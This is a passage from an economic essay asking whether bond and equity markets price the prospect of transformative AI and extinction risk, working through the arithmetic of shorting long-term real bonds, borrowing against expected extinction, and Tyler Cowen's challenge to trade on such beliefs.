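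Even if investors reacted late to the virus, that would not show that the early warnings were obviously right at the time. They also had to guess how governments would respond. A trader who sold her shares at the start of every alarming outbreak might have lost more on the outbreaks that faded than she gained in 2020.

### Fear of nuclear war

The Cold War is the closest parallel to AI in its stakes. Chow and colleagues mention a paper on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which found that shares did worse for companies headquartered in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. Some investors therefore thought about nuclear war in enough detail to value companies differently by location.

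This only shows that they considered a war that some companies would survive. A greater chance that everyone would die would have reduced the value of all shares, wherever the companies had their headquarters, so it would not have shown up in the comparison.

The studies of saving mostly found that people saved less if they thought war more likely, but they don't show whether the market priced the risk correctly either. To say whether interest rates were too low, one would need to know how likely a nuclear war really was, and nobody does. The same problem would arise with extinction risk from AI, even with perfect data on bond prices.

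### What a bet against long-term bonds could earn

The most direct way to bet that investors will come to expect transformative AI is to short long-term bonds. The table shows the profit from shorting a thirty-year real zero-coupon bond if its yield rises by one percentage point, as a share of what the bond would have cost had its yield not changed (author's arithmetic). It assumes that the seller earns the bond's original yield on the sale proceeds, so her only cost is what she pays to keep the position open.

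| When the yield rises | Profit before costs | After costs of 1% a year | After costs of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| After 5 years | 22% | 17% | 2% |
| After 10 years | 18% | 8% | −22% |
| After 15 years | 14% | −1% | −46% |

The longer a trader waits for yields to rise, the less profitable a bet against a bond becomes. The costs of holding the position add up, and as the bond gets closer to its payment date, a given rise in the yield reduces its price by less.

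Small investors can make a similar bet through funds that trade like shares. Chow and colleagues suggested selling short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US bonds. They also listed funds that do the short selling themselves, including TTT, which triples the result. Those funds bet against ordinary Treasuries, so they also gain or lose when investors' expectations of inflation change.

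Betting on higher yields can be expensive. One trader who looked into LTPZ reported that borrowing its shares cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. At those rates, yields would have to rise by one point within about three to four and a half years for the bet to break even (author's arithmetic).

In their model, investors who put a 20% chance on transformative AI by 2043 would demand a thirty-year real interest rate 1.1 percentage points higher than if they expected none. At 45%, the difference would be about three points. If all investors switched at once from expecting no transformative AI to one of these forecasts, selling a thirty-year bond short would earn 28% at the lower probability and 59% at the higher one (author's arithmetic). The model gives nearly the same interest rate whether AI is certain to kill everyone or certain to bring 30% growth, so a profit on the short sale wouldn't show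 which outcome investors had come to expect.

Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the Treasury market alone. Privately held Treasuries were worth about $17 trillion, and a three-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the loss would be on bonds with over ten years to maturity. But this is what bondholders would lose, and most of it wouldn't go to anyone who had predicted the rise. A trader profits only on the bonds she has sold short, and selling a large amount would push the price down before she had finished.

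The bet is much less attractive for someone worried mainly about extinction. Suppose a trader correctly puts the chance of extinction at 10% over thirty years, spread evenly, while everyone else puts it at zero. If they all come to agree with her tomorrow, she makes 10%. If they take ten years, the extinction risk over the bond's remaining twenty years is only 6.8%, so she makes 6.8% but pays about 10% in costs, and loses money despite having been right (author's arithmetic).

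### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to trade on their view. The challenge is fair. Someone who won't risk money on a forecast may not hold it firmly, and if none of the worried people trade, their knowledge can't reach prices through the market.

One reply is that a fast takeoff could kill everyone before the market corrects itself. Chow and colleagues think this reply requires believing both that the takeoff will happen practically overnight and that traders will be slow to see it coming, but it requires less than that. If bond prices collapsed a month before everyone died, a short seller would be rich but would have little time to enjoy or use the money. The trade is worthwhile for her only if the correction comes years ahead.

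Chow and colleagues propose borrowing, which is a better answer to this than short selling. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, she expects to repay only $5, and the loan remains attractive to her at any real rate below 100%. She doesn't need the market ever to agree with her. She could spend the money on herself or, as Chow and colleagues suggest, on AI safety research.

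The benefit of borrowing depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% over thirty years should be willing to pay only about 0.35 percentage points a year more for a loan than she otherwise would. At 50%, the figure is 2.3 points. Governments can borrow for thirty years at low bond yields, but individuals and charities usually pay considerably more. If the difference exceeds 0.35 points, as it easily could, the person who puts the chance at 10% does best to leave her finances unchanged.

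Cowen's challenge and Caplan's complaint about borrowing therefore have the same limit, which is that someone can sincerely put the risk at 10%, consider it the most important fact in the world, and still have no good trade.

Some people who expect rapid AI progress trade on that belief, as Christiano did when he bet against thirty-year government bonds. But a specialist who finds the risk alarming may think that the best use of her time and savings is to reduce it, which managing a short position for ten years would not do.

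### How the bets have gone

Betting against long-term real bonds just before the AI boom was very profitable. The thirty-year real rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end, which would have earned a short seller about 45% on a thirty-year zero-coupon bond (author's arithmetic). But Chow and colleagues thought inflation, Russia's war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. A trader who made the bet because of AI could therefore have profited even if AI did not cause the rise.

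The results since January 2023, when they published the idea, are more modest. If the thirty-year real rate has risen about as much as the ten-year rate seems to have, it went from 1.6% to between 2% and 3% by September 2026, and a short seller would have made between 10% and 31% before costs. Costs of 1% a year would have taken nearly 4 percentage points, and costs of 4% a year about 15, enough to turn the lower figure into a loss (author's arithmetic). Government debt, data-center construction and the fading appeal of Treasuries could all have contributed to the rise, so even a good profit would be weak evidence that investors were coming to share the specialists' view.

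People who bought into AI companies did far better. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and almost $1 trillion by June 2026. Part of that increase was money new investors put in, and ordinary investors couldn't buy the shares in 2023. But people who expected AI to improve quickly had an advantage over those who didn't, and market prices took years to reflect their view. This is some evidence of an information gap, though the gap concerns how capable and profitable AI would become.

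Profits from AI's unexpected progress can't show whether the market also misjudged the danger of extinction. Suppose a share in an AI company is worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Investors would pay $100 if they ignored extinction, or $90 if they put its chance at 10% and wanted no extra reward for risk. If AI then turned out to be three times as profitable as anyone expected, and nobody changed their mind about the danger, the price would rise to $300 in the first case and $270 in the second. A shareholder would triple her money either way (author's arithmetic).

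If investors had priced in a 1% annual risk of extinction, a fairly priced share should return about 3% more over three years, provided people survive, than it would have without the risk. Nobody could detect that difference in a gain of 200%.
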